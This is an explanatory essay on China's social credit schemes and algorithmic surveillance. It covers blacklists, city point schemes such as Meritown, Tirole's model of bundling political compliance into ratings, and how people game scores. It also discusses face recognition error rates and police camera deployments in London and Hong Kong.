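# Social credit systems and algorithmic surveillance: how AI could be used for centralised control, and how it compares with earlier methods

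## Social credit and algorithmic surveillance: definitions and history

China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, credit records and local rating schemes that the government uses to make people, firms and officials follow rules and keep promises. Algorithmic surveillance, which exists in many countries, is the broader practice of monitoring people with software that identifies them, links their records or flags their conduct. News reports often conflate the two. In China they overlap in several ways, but different agencies run them for different purposes, and police surveillance relies on AI much more than social credit does.

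Social credit and algorithmic surveillance both relate to centralised control, the power of a single authority to set rules for a whole population and get people to follow them. Every state has some of this power. Its reach depends on information as much as on force, because officials cannot punish a breach they don't know about or can't trace to a person.

### How control by records works

A system of this kind works in four steps. First, conduct enters a record when, for example, a court files an unpaid judgment, a camera stores an image or a neighbour makes a complaint. Second, the authority identifies the person behind the record. This is trivial if the record includes an identity number but hard if it is an anonymous post, in which case it is called deanonymisation. Third, the person is rated or flagged. A rating places people on a scale or a list, while a flag is a system's notice to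 officials that they should investigate or penalise someone. Fourth, officials punish or reward the person.

AI can take over part of any step. Face recognition identifies people, and statistical models flag them. Language models are AI systems that read and write text and can carry out multi-step tasks with it. They can go through messages and case files that used to need a human reader. Such software makes mistakes, and three statistical terms help describe them. The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a system looks for. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait.

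Whether any of this makes control more intensive depends on five measures: how many people the authority observes, in how much detail, how likely a breach is to be punished, how quickly punishment follows, and how much staff and money the work takes. Each can change without the others. A city that installs cameras observes more people, but the chance of punishment does not rise if no officer acts on the footage. China's grid workers, local employees who each monitor, help and report on the households in one small area, provide plenty of detail, but the state has to pay a worker for every area.

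### Four kinds of scheme under one name

Writers on China use "social credit" for at least four kinds of scheme.

| Scheme | Who runs it | What it records | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal blacklists and redlists | Courts and regulators | Serious breaches of laws or court orders; good compliance | Penalties from many agencies, or easier dealings with them |
| State financial credit records | People's Bank of China, the central bank | Loans and repayments | Lenders consult the record |
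| Commercial scores | Companies, such as Ant Financial with Sesame Credit | Data on users who choose to join | Discounts, easier loans and similar perks |
| City point schemes | Local governments | Breaches and good deeds named in a local catalogue | Mostly small local benefits |

The blacklists carry the heaviest penalties. A blacklist is an official list of people or firms to be penalised for recorded conduct, and a redlist is an official list of those to be rewarded. The best-known blacklist is the judgment defaulter list, the courts' public list of people and firms found able but unwilling to obey a court order, usually to pay a debt. The Supreme People's Court started it in 2013 with roughly 32,000 names. When one agency blacklists a person or firm, many other agencies add their own penalties, a practice called joint punishment. In *Untrustworthy*, the legal scholar Jeremy Daum gives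 the example of a food company that the food regulator blacklists for selling tainted goods, which can count against the company if it later applies to trade in securities. Daum says that bans on buying air tickets are essentially unique to the judgment defaulter list. Foreign reports often present these bans as typical of social credit.

The central bank's records look much more like ordinary credit records. Its Credit Reference Center, founded in 2006, held basic financial files on 990 million people by 2019, and it has no blacklist. Sesame Credit, a private company, does score each user, but users can leave. The commercial and official schemes have not always been fully separate, though. Sesame Credit at one time deducted points from people who had defaulted on court fines.

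City point schemes are the closest match to the popular picture of social credit. A resident typically starts with a set number of points, and officials add or subtract points according to a published list. Daum counted a few dozen regions with such schemes. He found that residents lost points for breaching legal duties, and that the stakes were so low that most citizens did not know the schemes existed. For a drunk driver, for example, the criminal penalty matters far more than the lost points.

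People in China also confuse these schemes. In an August 2026 column in Caixin, *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* ("Does 'Credit China' cure every credit problem?"), Liu Xinhai, a vice-president of the Beijing Credit Society, complained that a well-known professor's video had lumped together public credit information, personal financial credit, court defaults and reputation on internet platforms. Viewers could conclude that the government's Credit China website handles all of them. Liu worried that people who cannot tell which kind of credit problem they have go to the wrong office or pay a tout who promises to clean their record.

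### The belief in a single score

Many people outside China believe that the state uses AI to give every citizen a single score based on everything they do. *Система соціального кредиту* ("The social credit system"), a piece by Nesterenko (2026) for the Ukrainian broadcaster 2+2, describes a system in which data from street cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour goes into one giant database. The system rates each person continuously, deducts points for jaywalking or careless comments, and stops people from buying train tickets when their rating falls.

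Sesame Credit's scores, some cities' points schemes, the courts' travel bans and police cameras all exist, but it is a mistake to treat them as one integrated system. According to Daum, neither the 2014 planning document that set the system's course nor any other high-level legal authority on social credit mentions a score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, updated in May 2022, also found no single integrated system and described a "system of systems". The study identified 47 institutions that helped shape it, some with conflicting aims, and thousands of governing documents but no clear definition of "credit". It attributed part of the misunderstanding to the planning document's end date of 2020, which foreign media took as the launch date of a single integrated system.

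Nothing since then has produced a national score. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted that new government guidelines issued that year still did not fit the image of universal scoring run from the centre. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported on a study published in October 2026 by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University. The study again described separate systems under separate agencies and localities, with behavioural ratings for residents in only a limited number of cities.

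Analysts disagree about what the planners originally wanted. MERICS holds that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. Larry Catá Backer (2025), in *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*, a commentary named after the 2025 guidelines it discusses, reads the early project as more ambitious: pooled data would produce scores, scores would have consequences across many fields, and those consequences would become new data. In his view, this vision failed because officials fought over their own silos. The published documents support MERICS on the question of a score, though Backer may well be right about what some of the people involved hoped for. Neither thinks such a system exists today.

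The term also has a general meaning, which adds to the confusion. Wessel Reijers defined a social credit system as one that tracks many everyday behaviours, produces an overall score, and uses rewards and punishments. In reply, Daum doubted that China's system would meet this definition.

The real system can still do harm, even though the popular account of it is a myth. MERICS points out that the system enforces all laws, including censorship rules, and that officials have used it beyond its intended scope. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. Some public schools elsewhere refused pupils because their parents were on the judgment defaulter list.

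### Police surveillance is a separate matter

The cameras that people associate with social credit mostly belong to another part of the Chinese state. The police run their own data systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, which gathers records and flags people for investigation. MERICS found that official policy does not make political surveillance of individuals part of social credit, and that the security platforms used for it are more invasive than social credit, have grown faster and face far fewer limits.

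Social credit blacklists and police flags also work differently. A blacklist records people and firms for something an authority says they have already done, and agencies publish it because public shame is part of the penalty. A police flag goes to officers, sometimes without the person's knowledge, and may rest on a guess about what that person will do. Social credit runs largely on records that government offices create anyway, such as fines, permits and licences. Daum therefore argues that it does not really widen what the state collects. This slightly understates the change, since MERICS notes that companies must report more to their regulators.

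The difference in technology matters most for judging AI, because the police systems show more about what AI does for a controlling state than social credit does. MERICS called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes, dependent on human investigations, reports and decisions. Work described as big data often meant digitising forms and uploading spreadsheets. Only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various sector blacklists effectively reached the central databases. Those figures are several years old and sharing has probably improved, but at the time the system's main difficulty was moving files between offices.

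Lin's 2026 study examines what happens when officials add AI and predictive algorithms to social ratings. In IANS's summary, Lin expects better risk assessment and more efficient agencies, but warns that without strict rules on data, the ratings could turn from a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. One of his examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines databases to find poor households and get welfare to them. Linking records in this way could also be used to watch behaviour.

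### From bank credit to law enforcement

Social credit in China began as a response to a banking problem. In the 1990s many Chinese people and small firms, especially in the countryside, had no documented financial history, so lenders could not judge their creditworthiness. In 1999 the businesswoman Huang Wenyun, who had dealt with untrustworthy partners at home and had studied credit management in the United States, sent a report to Premier Zhu Rongji, who ordered the central bank to act. That September the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences began a research project, partly with Huang's money, and its members translated 17 American credit reporting laws. By January 2000 they had written *National Credit Management System*, and Zhu told ten ministries and commissions to study how to build such a system.

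The Communist Party announced at its 2002 congress that it would build a social credit system, but it had not settled what the finished system would look like. The financial part advanced quickly while the rest lagged. According to MERICS, the aim began to shift in about 2011 from rating borrowers to tackling a broad set of social problems, including food scandals, pollution, unpaid wages and corruption. An offender fined in one province could carry on in another, which a shared record was meant to prevent.

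The financial purpose was still prominent in early 2014. ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (2014) cited a state media report that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, planned to have a nationwide electronic system tracking each citizen's credit history by 2017. Weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020). It covered commerce, government, society and the courts, and called for a working mechanism of rewards and punishments by 2020. Since then 43 cities have run pilot projects.

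Private companies briefly had an official role. In 2015 the central bank let eight firms, including Ant Financial's Sesame Credit and Tencent, prepare to offer personal credit reporting. By mid-2017 it had decided to license none of them, because they had conflicts of interest and would not share data with one another. It later licensed a joint company, Baihang Credit, in which each of the eight holds 8 per cent and an industry association holds 36 per cent. The companies kept their own scores, which worked much like loyalty programmes. The central government also limited what cities could do, and in 2019 the NDRC ruled out punishing people for low personal scores.

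The current policy dates from March 2025, when the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued Opinions on improving the system, which direct officials but are not a statute. The State Council's English summary reports 23 measures and quotes the NDRC as admitting that rules remain inconsistent and agencies share too little information. The full text, which Backer reproduces, is meant to fix both problems. It requires agencies to share information by default, has the NDRC compile a complete credit record for each subject, and adds blacklists for property, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts. It also requires governments' breaches of their own contracts to be recorded. Localities may still rate individuals, but only to guide the granting of rewards. The text singles out only blockchain for study, and none of the 23 measures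 mentions AI.

### The national law

China has no national social credit law as of early December 2026. Officials had a draft for internal review in December 2020, and the NDRC published one for comment in November 2022. The legislature's five-year plan, translated by NPC Observer (2023), put the bill in its second category, for drafts to submit "when the conditions become ripe", and made the State Council responsible for submitting it. The 2025 Opinions again called for the law's passage. In January 2026, NPC Observer's tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the bill as not yet enacted.

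The available evidence suggests that China had not passed a social credit law by November 2026, though this is an inference. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for first review and a further group for preparation, none of them on social credit. Legislators also take up bills from outside the plan, as they did in August with a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law. But the state news agency's accounts of the June session (Xinhua's *China's top legislature convenes standing committee session* (2026)), the August session (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)) and the November agenda (Xinhua's *China's top legislature to review draft law on Antarctic activities, environmental protection* (2026)) mention no social credit bill either. Because bills usually need more than one reading, a social credit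 law is very unlikely to have passed without appearing in any of these reports. The Antarctic law, for example, reached its third reading in November, eleven months after its first.

The system is still expanding through new regulations. According to the law firm CMS, NDRC rules in force since 1 April 2026 govern credit repair, the procedure companies use to have negative entries removed from the public databases. Sector regulators and local governments also keep writing their own rules, so the conduct that is penalised still varies by industry and city.

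## How points and blacklists turn conduct into a rating

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas have documented one Chinese city's point scheme in detail. The city, which they call "Meritown" to hide its identity, is a county-level city of a million people in the northeast. Their article *Trusting by Numbers* (2024) draws on the city's 2019 rulebook, 45 other local policy documents, and fieldwork between 2019 and 2022 that included more than 100 interviews. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), gives the main figures. Meritown has a reputation as a national model, but it is not typical. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such a scheme, and Meritown's covered the widest range of conduct.

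### The Meritown rules

The city gives every adult a score and links it to their national identity number. Everyone starts with 1,000 points, which puts them in class A. The eight classes run from AAA down to D. People in AAA get benefits such as a discount on heating bills, while people in D face police monitoring.

The rulebook contains 389 rules. Under 124 of them people gain points, for donations, volunteering, government work, public honours or reporting problems. The other 265 punish conduct that ranges from economic offences and disorder to defying authority. A few of the values show the scale:

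| Conduct | Effect |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| 10 hours of volunteering | +2 |
| Going without a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching in a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Drunk-driving conviction | Drops a person from AAA to B |

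A local office runs the scheme under the joint supervision of the city's Party secretary and mayor. Traffic police, banks and other agencies supply it with records, and staff of the village or residential committee report everyday conduct, such as how a household disposes of its rubbish. Residents can appeal online.

The score is simple arithmetic:

S = 1,000 + Σ (pₖ × nₖ)

Here pₖ is the number of points for one kind of act, negative if the act is an offence, and nₖ is the number of times that act appears in the person's file. The total normally determines the class, but any of 71 severe offences lowers the class at once, whatever the total.

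An imaginary schoolteacher in 2020 starts with 1,000 points. She gains 100 for helping with disease control and 12 for volunteering for 60 hours, at 2 points per 10 hours. Officials deduct 20 for private tutoring and 10 for going out once without a mask, which leaves her with 1,082. If she successfully appeals the mask penalty, her score rises to 1,092. If a court then convicts her of drunk driving, her rating falls to B or lower, regardless of her extra points.

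The published values for volunteering do not match. At 2 points per 10 hours, 300 hours should earn 60 points, but SCCEI also lists 300 hours as earning 50. Both could be right if the rulebook caps the reward or if different groups earn points at different rates, but SCCEI does not explain the difference. If there is a cap, the formula above would overstate what people who volunteer the most earn. The discrepancy matters little, because a person who loses 50 points needs either 250 or 300 hours to regain them.

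### What the weights reveal

A points table puts very different acts on one scale. Someone who abuses a family member loses 50 points, which 300 hours of volunteering would restore. The head of a bankrupt company also loses 50, even if the bankruptcy was nobody's fault. A court would consider intent and circumstances, which a fixed table leaves out. The points do not replace the criminal law, so an abuser who restores the score by volunteering can still face prosecution.

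Political offences make up 25 per cent of the severe offences (about 18 of the 71), the largest share. Economic offences account for 20 per cent, and moral or ethical ones for 10 per cent. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning, or taking a grievance to the local government. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it, and they have an interest in doing so when the complaint is about them.

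Laws and regulations already cover 66 per cent of the offences in the local rulebook and 83 per cent of the severe ones. Roughly 90 penalties, including about a dozen severe ones, rest on the rulebook alone. The city government uses these to extend its authority into morals and social life.

Officials can also change a points table much faster than a legislature can change a law. During the pandemic they quickly added the penalty for going without a mask and the reward for disease control, which was worth as much as 500 hours of volunteering at the standard rate. When the city ran a civic engagement campaign, it added more rewards for volunteers.

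Most of the rules apply to everyone, but the minority aimed at particular groups are heavily biased against rural residents. SCCEI reports that 81 per cent of rewards and 67 per cent of penalties apply to everyone. It also reports that rural residents face 28 per cent of penalties and get 6 per cent of reward opportunities, against 12 and 48 per cent for urban residents. These figures are compatible only if the second set counts just the rules aimed at particular groups. On that reading, about 24 penalties and one or two rewards are aimed at rural residents, and about 10 penalties and 11 rewards at urban residents.

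Government employees face the closest scrutiny. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. They also have more ways to gain points, and they must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. Since 2020, only volunteering has counted towards this requirement. Promotion matters more than a heating discount, so the scheme probably has more power over the city's own staff than over most residents. Liu and Rona-Tas likewise conclude that the state uses the scheme to discipline its own agents as well as the public.

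Some of these rules conflict with current national policy, which lets cities use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Police monitoring of everyone in class D would be an example.

### Blacklists, commercial scores and company grades

To blacklist a person or firm, an authority decides whether they meet a legal criterion, without counting points. Volunteering, for example, cannot offset a court's finding that someone belongs on the judgment defaulter list. The consequences, which include travel bans, are heavier than those of most point deductions, but the debtor knows which finding to contest. This kind of rating needs no AI, because the court has already decided who belongs on the list.

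Commercial scores such as Sesame Credit use AI the most. A company chooses an outcome to predict, usually whether a customer will repay a loan. Software then searches the records of past customers for patterns associated with repayment. The score is often a weighted sum, as in Meritown, but the software chooses the weights that best fit the data, whereas Meritown's officials set theirs by judgement. The software's weights therefore don't reflect anyone's view of right and wrong, and a customer can lose points for something harmless that is common among people who default.

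The economist Jean Tirole noted one such signal in a 2020 draft of *Digital Dystopia*: a Sesame Credit score already took account of the scores of the user's friends. Technology firms also helped to shape the official system's infrastructure while protecting their own interests. *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, a dissertation based on qualitative research, describes how the state gave them vague goals and little guidance.

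The central government is now building a graded system for companies. The General Office of the State Council issued its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) on 29 March. Under the plan, government departments assess how well a company complies with laws and regulations, while credit agencies and industry associations separately assess how likely it is to default on its commercial obligations. The plan also encourages credit agencies to use the official results in their own ratings.

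The NDRC gives each company a general grade, and industry regulators then grade the company for their own sectors. Both grades normally run from A to D. The regulator decides how much weight the general grade carries, but a company with a general D cannot receive an A from its industry regulator, which resembles Meritown's class override. Departments must publish their rules and re-evaluate a company at least once a year. A good industry grade can bring faster services and count in the company's favour when officials hand out subsidies. Regulators are also meant to supervise companies differently according to their grades.

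The plan gives companies more protection than a vague points table would. A company can file an objection with the department that graded it, and the department must correct the grade if the objection is valid. After a minimum period, the company can apply to have a negative record repaired, and if it succeeds, the authorities must grade it again. Officials may not use grades to keep companies out of a market or to reduce public services that the law guarantees. Industry regulators have until the end of 2026 to remove local company ratings that do not follow national rules for the industry.

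None of the plan's twelve articles mentions AI. Larry Catá Backer, who published the text with an English translation, expects technology, including some automated decisions, to be critical to producing and assessing the grades. That is plausible for a system that must regularly re-evaluate large numbers of companies. But the plan requires only shared databases and published rules, which officials could provide with ordinary software.

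### How much AI the city schemes use

Meritown's formula needs no AI either, but some cities describe more advanced systems. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) examined rules, platforms and apps from a selection of cities in early 2024. Some cities claimed to use highly complex models that assess people in real time, while others only added and deducted points. The study relied on public material, so these are the cities' own descriptions. An algorithm is any fixed procedure for calculating something, including Meritown's addition. Digital Asia Hub's *All Carrots and No Sticks* describes the personal scores that Xiamen and Fuzhou introduced in 2018 as algorithmic, which therefore doesn't show whether they used AI.

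Schemes that look automated can still depend on people. In rural Zhejiang, an app called Xiangcun Ding scores villagers' morality. For *Rating villagers' morality*, Wang, Sun and Li (2026) visited ten villages in the Jiande area and found that the scoring was only "seemingly automated". It relied on the administrative power of local governments and on support from the technology company Alibaba. The scheme also drew legitimacy from the work points of the Mao era, when rural collectives credited villagers with points for their labour.

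According to IANS, Lin Jianxing, whose study of AI in social ratings appeared in the Journal of Sichuan Normal University, describes these ratings as data mining that turns people's online and offline activities into scores that officials use to predict behaviour. A score may not appear to change anyone's legal rights, but it can affect their access to healthcare, loans and government programmes. Lin warns that poor data or a badly designed model would make ratings inaccurate and unfair, and that relying heavily on algorithms could make them opaque and discriminatory.

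The schoolteacher in Meritown can check her score by hand and see which entry is wrong, but she could not do this if a learned model computed it from hundreds of signals. Lin's argument is about what could happen as AI spreads through government, which the State Council called for in a 2025 action plan. It is not evidence that cities already rate residents this way.

### Why a state would put politics into the score

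In Meritown, petitioning and drunk driving count towards the same rating. Tirole's *Digital dystopia* (2021), the published version of the earlier draft, uses an economic model to explain why a government would combine them. A potential business partner wants to know whether someone is honest, and cares much less whether that person has criticised the government. People would ignore the political record if the government published it separately. By publishing only a combined rating, the government makes obedience necessary for anyone who wants to look honest.

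Private companies use the same method. Tirole gives the example of the travel site Booking.com, whose default ranking considers whether hotels pay their fees to the site on time. Guests have no interest in those payments, but they look at the ranking, so hotels have a reason to pay promptly.

In the 2020 draft, each person chooses whether to treat others well and whether to comply with the state. Treating others well leaves the person worse off by c and others better off by e. The person also gets satisfaction of v × e from it, where v, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about doing good. Complying carries a psychological burden, θ, which is high for committed dissenters and negative for people who like the government's demands. Strangers see only the rating, and R is the value of a good rating compared with a bad one.

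If the state reports the two kinds of conduct separately, a person treats others well when

ve − c + R ≥ 0

and complies only when θ is zero or less. If the state bundles them, a good rating requires both. Tirole assumes that c is at least as large as e, so nobody treats others well without a reward in reputation. A person with a positive θ then does both when

ve − c + R ≥ θ

and otherwise does neither.

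Suppose two people both have a v of 0.6, e and c are both 1, and R is 0.7. Treating others well leaves each of them better off by 0.6 − 1 + 0.7 = 0.3. Under separate reports, both treat others well and neither complies with the state. Under bundling, the first person, whose θ is 0.2, complies to keep the good rating. The second, whose θ is 0.5, finds compliance too burdensome, loses the good rating and so stops treating others well.

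This example keeps R fixed. In Tirole's main case, R also shrinks under bundling, because a bad rating might now mean that someone is a dissenter rather than a bad neighbour. The rating therefore reveals less about character, and people who behave badly can blame their rating on dissent. A government accepts this only if it cares enough about obedience, so the model predicts that only sufficiently autocratic governments will bundle.

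Material penalties strengthen the effect. Tirole's online appendix to *Digital Dystopia* adds an economic penalty, P, for people on the blacklist, such as the loss of discounts. This has the same effect as reducing by P what a person loses by treating others well. If P were 0.3 in the example, the second person would gain 0.6 from a good rating, more than the 0.5 lost by complying, and would give in too.

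The model also implies several conditions for success. Bundling works best among strangers, because friends and neighbours already know how a person behaves and can ignore the rating. The state must prevent private companies from publishing rival scores, since they would leave out politics and people would prefer their scores. The state must also commit to a public formula. If officials could decide ratings afterwards, they would be tempted to mark down dissenters whatever their other conduct. People could then learn nothing about honesty from the rating and would stop consulting it.

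Tirole extends the model to guilt by association. If contact with a blacklisted person can put someone else on the blacklist, people will avoid dissenters to protect themselves. This adds to the pressure on dissenters, but it also destroys friendships and working relationships that benefited both sides. AI matters more here than in the basic model. A government can publish a combined rating without AI, but to punish association it needs to know who associates with whom, and Tirole argues that face recognition and the analysis of communications have made this much easier.

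The model fits some of the facts about China. Meritown's rules on petitioning are a clear case of bundling, and Tirole quotes the legal scholar Xin Dai on how Suining and Qingzhen similarly used scoring against petitions and online complaints. The central bank refused to license the eight private scoring companies, which is consistent with the need for a monopoly, although Tirole does not know whether this was a reason.

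Other facts fit the model less well. Ratings can influence people only if somebody consults them, yet Daum found that most citizens did not know the city schemes existed. The model also predicts that bundling will achieve little in close-knit communities, and many of the Zhejiang villages are presumably close-knit. Tirole called the draft "an exercise in (social) science fiction" and did not test the model on data. The model explains why a government might want to include petitioning in the score, but whether this makes people obey is an empirical question.

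### How people game a published table

A public formula shows people what the authorities reward, which they need to know if the score is to change their behaviour. It also lets them collect points without becoming more trustworthy. Meritown's officials have a particularly strong reason to do this, because they need points for promotion that they can earn only by volunteering. They can meet this requirement with the easiest volunteering available, whether or not it is useful.

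People may also neglect whatever the score leaves out. In the 2020 draft, Tirole shows that when only part of life counts towards a rating, people behave better in that part and worse in the rest than they would if everything counted or nothing did. Rating more of life can even reduce the total amount of good conduct. In a 2022 lecture, *Privacy and the Control of Citizens*, Tirole attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who behave well in public feel entitled to behave worse in private.

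Chen and Grossklags take a more favourable view of published rules, arguing that rigid and fairly transparent technology makes social credit harder to game, even though unpublished local rules still have some influence. They are probably right about the calculation, since a clerk cannot easily change how the points are added up. But the clerk can still record false working hours or omit real ones.

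*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, shows how much the recording matters. It draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation of a personal scoring scheme in Longshan, in northern China. Officially, volunteer hours were the main difference between a low-scoring community track and a high-scoring city track, but the people running the scheme applied the hours and the entry rules flexibly.

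The highest scorers were *dama*, middle-aged and older women who had plenty of free time and close ties to the organisers. Employed Party members came second, held back by a lack of time. Some street cleaners and maintenance workers had plenty of time and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores were still near zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to their weak connections with the organisers. If so, the score measured access to the organisers at least as much as public spirit. This evidence comes from records and direct observation, so it is a better guide to gaming than Chen and Grossklags's reading of published documents.

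The people who run a scheme can also game it. Cities receive scores for how well they implement social credit, so their officials benefit from records that show success. In *Governing Everything*, a dissertation on Meritown, Liu found that the need to demonstrate effective government shaped the data, and that agencies collected it only from certain groups and for selected purposes. Liu compared the result to a zoo because the data showed a controlled environment and missed the complexity of life outside it. The scheme therefore did not give the state the clearer view of society that it was partly meant to provide.

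A company can make its score harder to game by keeping the formula secret, as lenders often do, but a government that did the same would leave people unsure which conduct to change. More sophisticated calculation would not help much either, because the distortions in Longshan and Meritown arose earlier, when someone decided whose conduct to record. To remove that discretion, a government would have to record conduct automatically and match each record to the right person.

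## How records are tied to a named person

A station camera may film a man jumping a ticket barrier, but nobody can fine him, lower his score or put him on a blacklist until someone identifies him. Station managers can still use the film to justify posting another guard at the barrier.

Some links between records and people are exact. If two offices both store a person's identity number, ordinary database software can join their files, and AI adds little. AI has made far more difference to links that are estimates, such as a judgement that a face on film belongs to the person in a passport photo, or that two accounts have the same author.

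### Identity numbers, phones and number plates

China's national identity number links many official records, including Meritown's scores, and distinguishes people who share a name. Companies and other organisations have an equivalent, the unified social credit code.

Phone numbers also link online activity to a named person. Chinese law requires mobile operators and online platforms to check their users' real identities, and platforms commonly do so through a phone number. An investigator can therefore use a platform's records to trace a post to an account and its phone number, then use the mobile operator's records to find the subscriber's identity number.

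A phone's location history can reveal its owner even without a name attached. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. It also cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87 per cent of the US population. To name a person who has been singled out, an investigator still needs a second record that contains both the name and some of the same details, such as a home address and a workplace.

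To link a number plate to a person, software must first turn the picture of the plate into text. It can then look up the vehicle's registered owner, who may not be the driver. In Hong Kong, the police camera network will read plates and monitor crowds as well as track suspects, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

### How face recognition works

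Two photographs of the same person are never identical, so face recognition software turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the software on many photographs so that pictures of the same person get similar embeddings and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. To search for someone, the software compares the embedding of the new image with those of people already enrolled and gives each comparison a similarity score.

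The operator sets a threshold, and the software reports a match when a score exceeds it. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.60. A stranger who resembles a wanted man scores 0.63 and triggers a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.70 prevents this error, but the software may then miss the wanted man himself if he is filmed in poor light and scores only 0.66. With the same software and images, the operator can reduce false matches only by accepting more misses.

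The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures two error rates in commercial identification software. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return a match. Both rates depend on the match threshold and the number of people enrolled (NIST, 2021), so a claim that a system is "99 per cent accurate" means little without those two figures.

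The best face recognition software makes few errors on good photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 15 of every 10,000 searches for people in the database, and returned a false match in 10 of every 10,000 searches for people outside it. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest tests, including a search among 12 million identities, and that its errors on visa and border images had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account of its results, and it gives rankings and relative gains instead of error rates.

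### Why false matches grow with scale

A tiny chance of confusing two faces can still produce many errors, because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the watchlist. Let f be the chance that one comparison between two different people produces a match, N the number of people on the watchlist, and M the number of passers-by who are not on it. If the comparisons are independent, the expected number of people falsely matched is

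M × [1 − (1 − f)ᴺ]

which is close to M × N × f as long as N × f is small. Doubling either the crowd or the watchlist therefore roughly doubles the false matches, and doubling both roughly quadruples them.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) provides a starting point. It uses live facial recognition, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. Keeping the threshold and image quality constant gives these estimates:

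| Faces scanned | Size of watchlist | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | As in London | 10 |
| 3 million | 10 times larger | 100 |
| 30 million | As in London | 100 |
| 30 million | 10 times larger | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1,000 times larger | About 100,000 |

These figures are rough because relatives look alike, so real comparisons are not fully independent. An operator could also raise the threshold as the watchlist grew and accept more misses. The table still shows why results from a van with a limited watchlist do not apply to a national network that searches for millions of people. At the false positive rate in NEC's 2024 result, three million searches for people outside the database would produce about 3,000 false matches.

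### What police forces have found

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition produced 10 false alerts in a year of deployments to September 2025. None of the false alerts led to an arrest. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits those deployments with 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,100 faces. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts and about 99 per cent of them were right. A later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports a total of more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces in the previous year.

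Police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of which the force says were correct (Biometric Update, *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*).

The railways had much worse results. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and received one alert, which was false. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by a British civil liberties group, called these figures "laughable". The trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that it still had only one false match and no arrests had come directly from face recognition.

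The software hardly ever mistook a stranger for a wanted person in either place. The Met had about one false alert per 300,000 faces, and the railways had one in more than 500,000. The two differed in how many wanted people the cameras found, which depends on who is on the watchlist and where police put the cameras. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reported that the Met chose Croydon for its fixed cameras because of high crime rates and earlier deployments there. Those cameras scanned 470,000 people with one false alert.

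These counts leave out the wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised, and nobody knows how many there were. A police force can achieve a very low false alert rate partly by setting a high match threshold, which also makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but the figures do not justify dismissing the problem. By a conventional test, eight out of ten would be significant unless at least 44 per cent of the people scanned were Black, and only about one in seven Londoners is. The Met may have used a different comparison, and the people its cameras scan are not a representative sample of the city. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also contribute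 to the imbalance, because software tends to confuse people who look alike.

A watchlist search can identify only the people on the list. In Croydon, the police delete the images of everyone else. A state that searches all its identity photographs could try to identify every passer-by. This would allow control on a much larger scale, but accurate matching would also be much harder.

Hong Kong is now applying face recognition to a permanent camera network. Police activated it across their SmartView cameras on 16 November 2026 and plan to reach 60,000 cameras by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). The force told the state-run Global Times that the network also safeguards national security. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports the force's assurances that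 it will keep personal data for at most six months and that officers will review whatever the system picks out.

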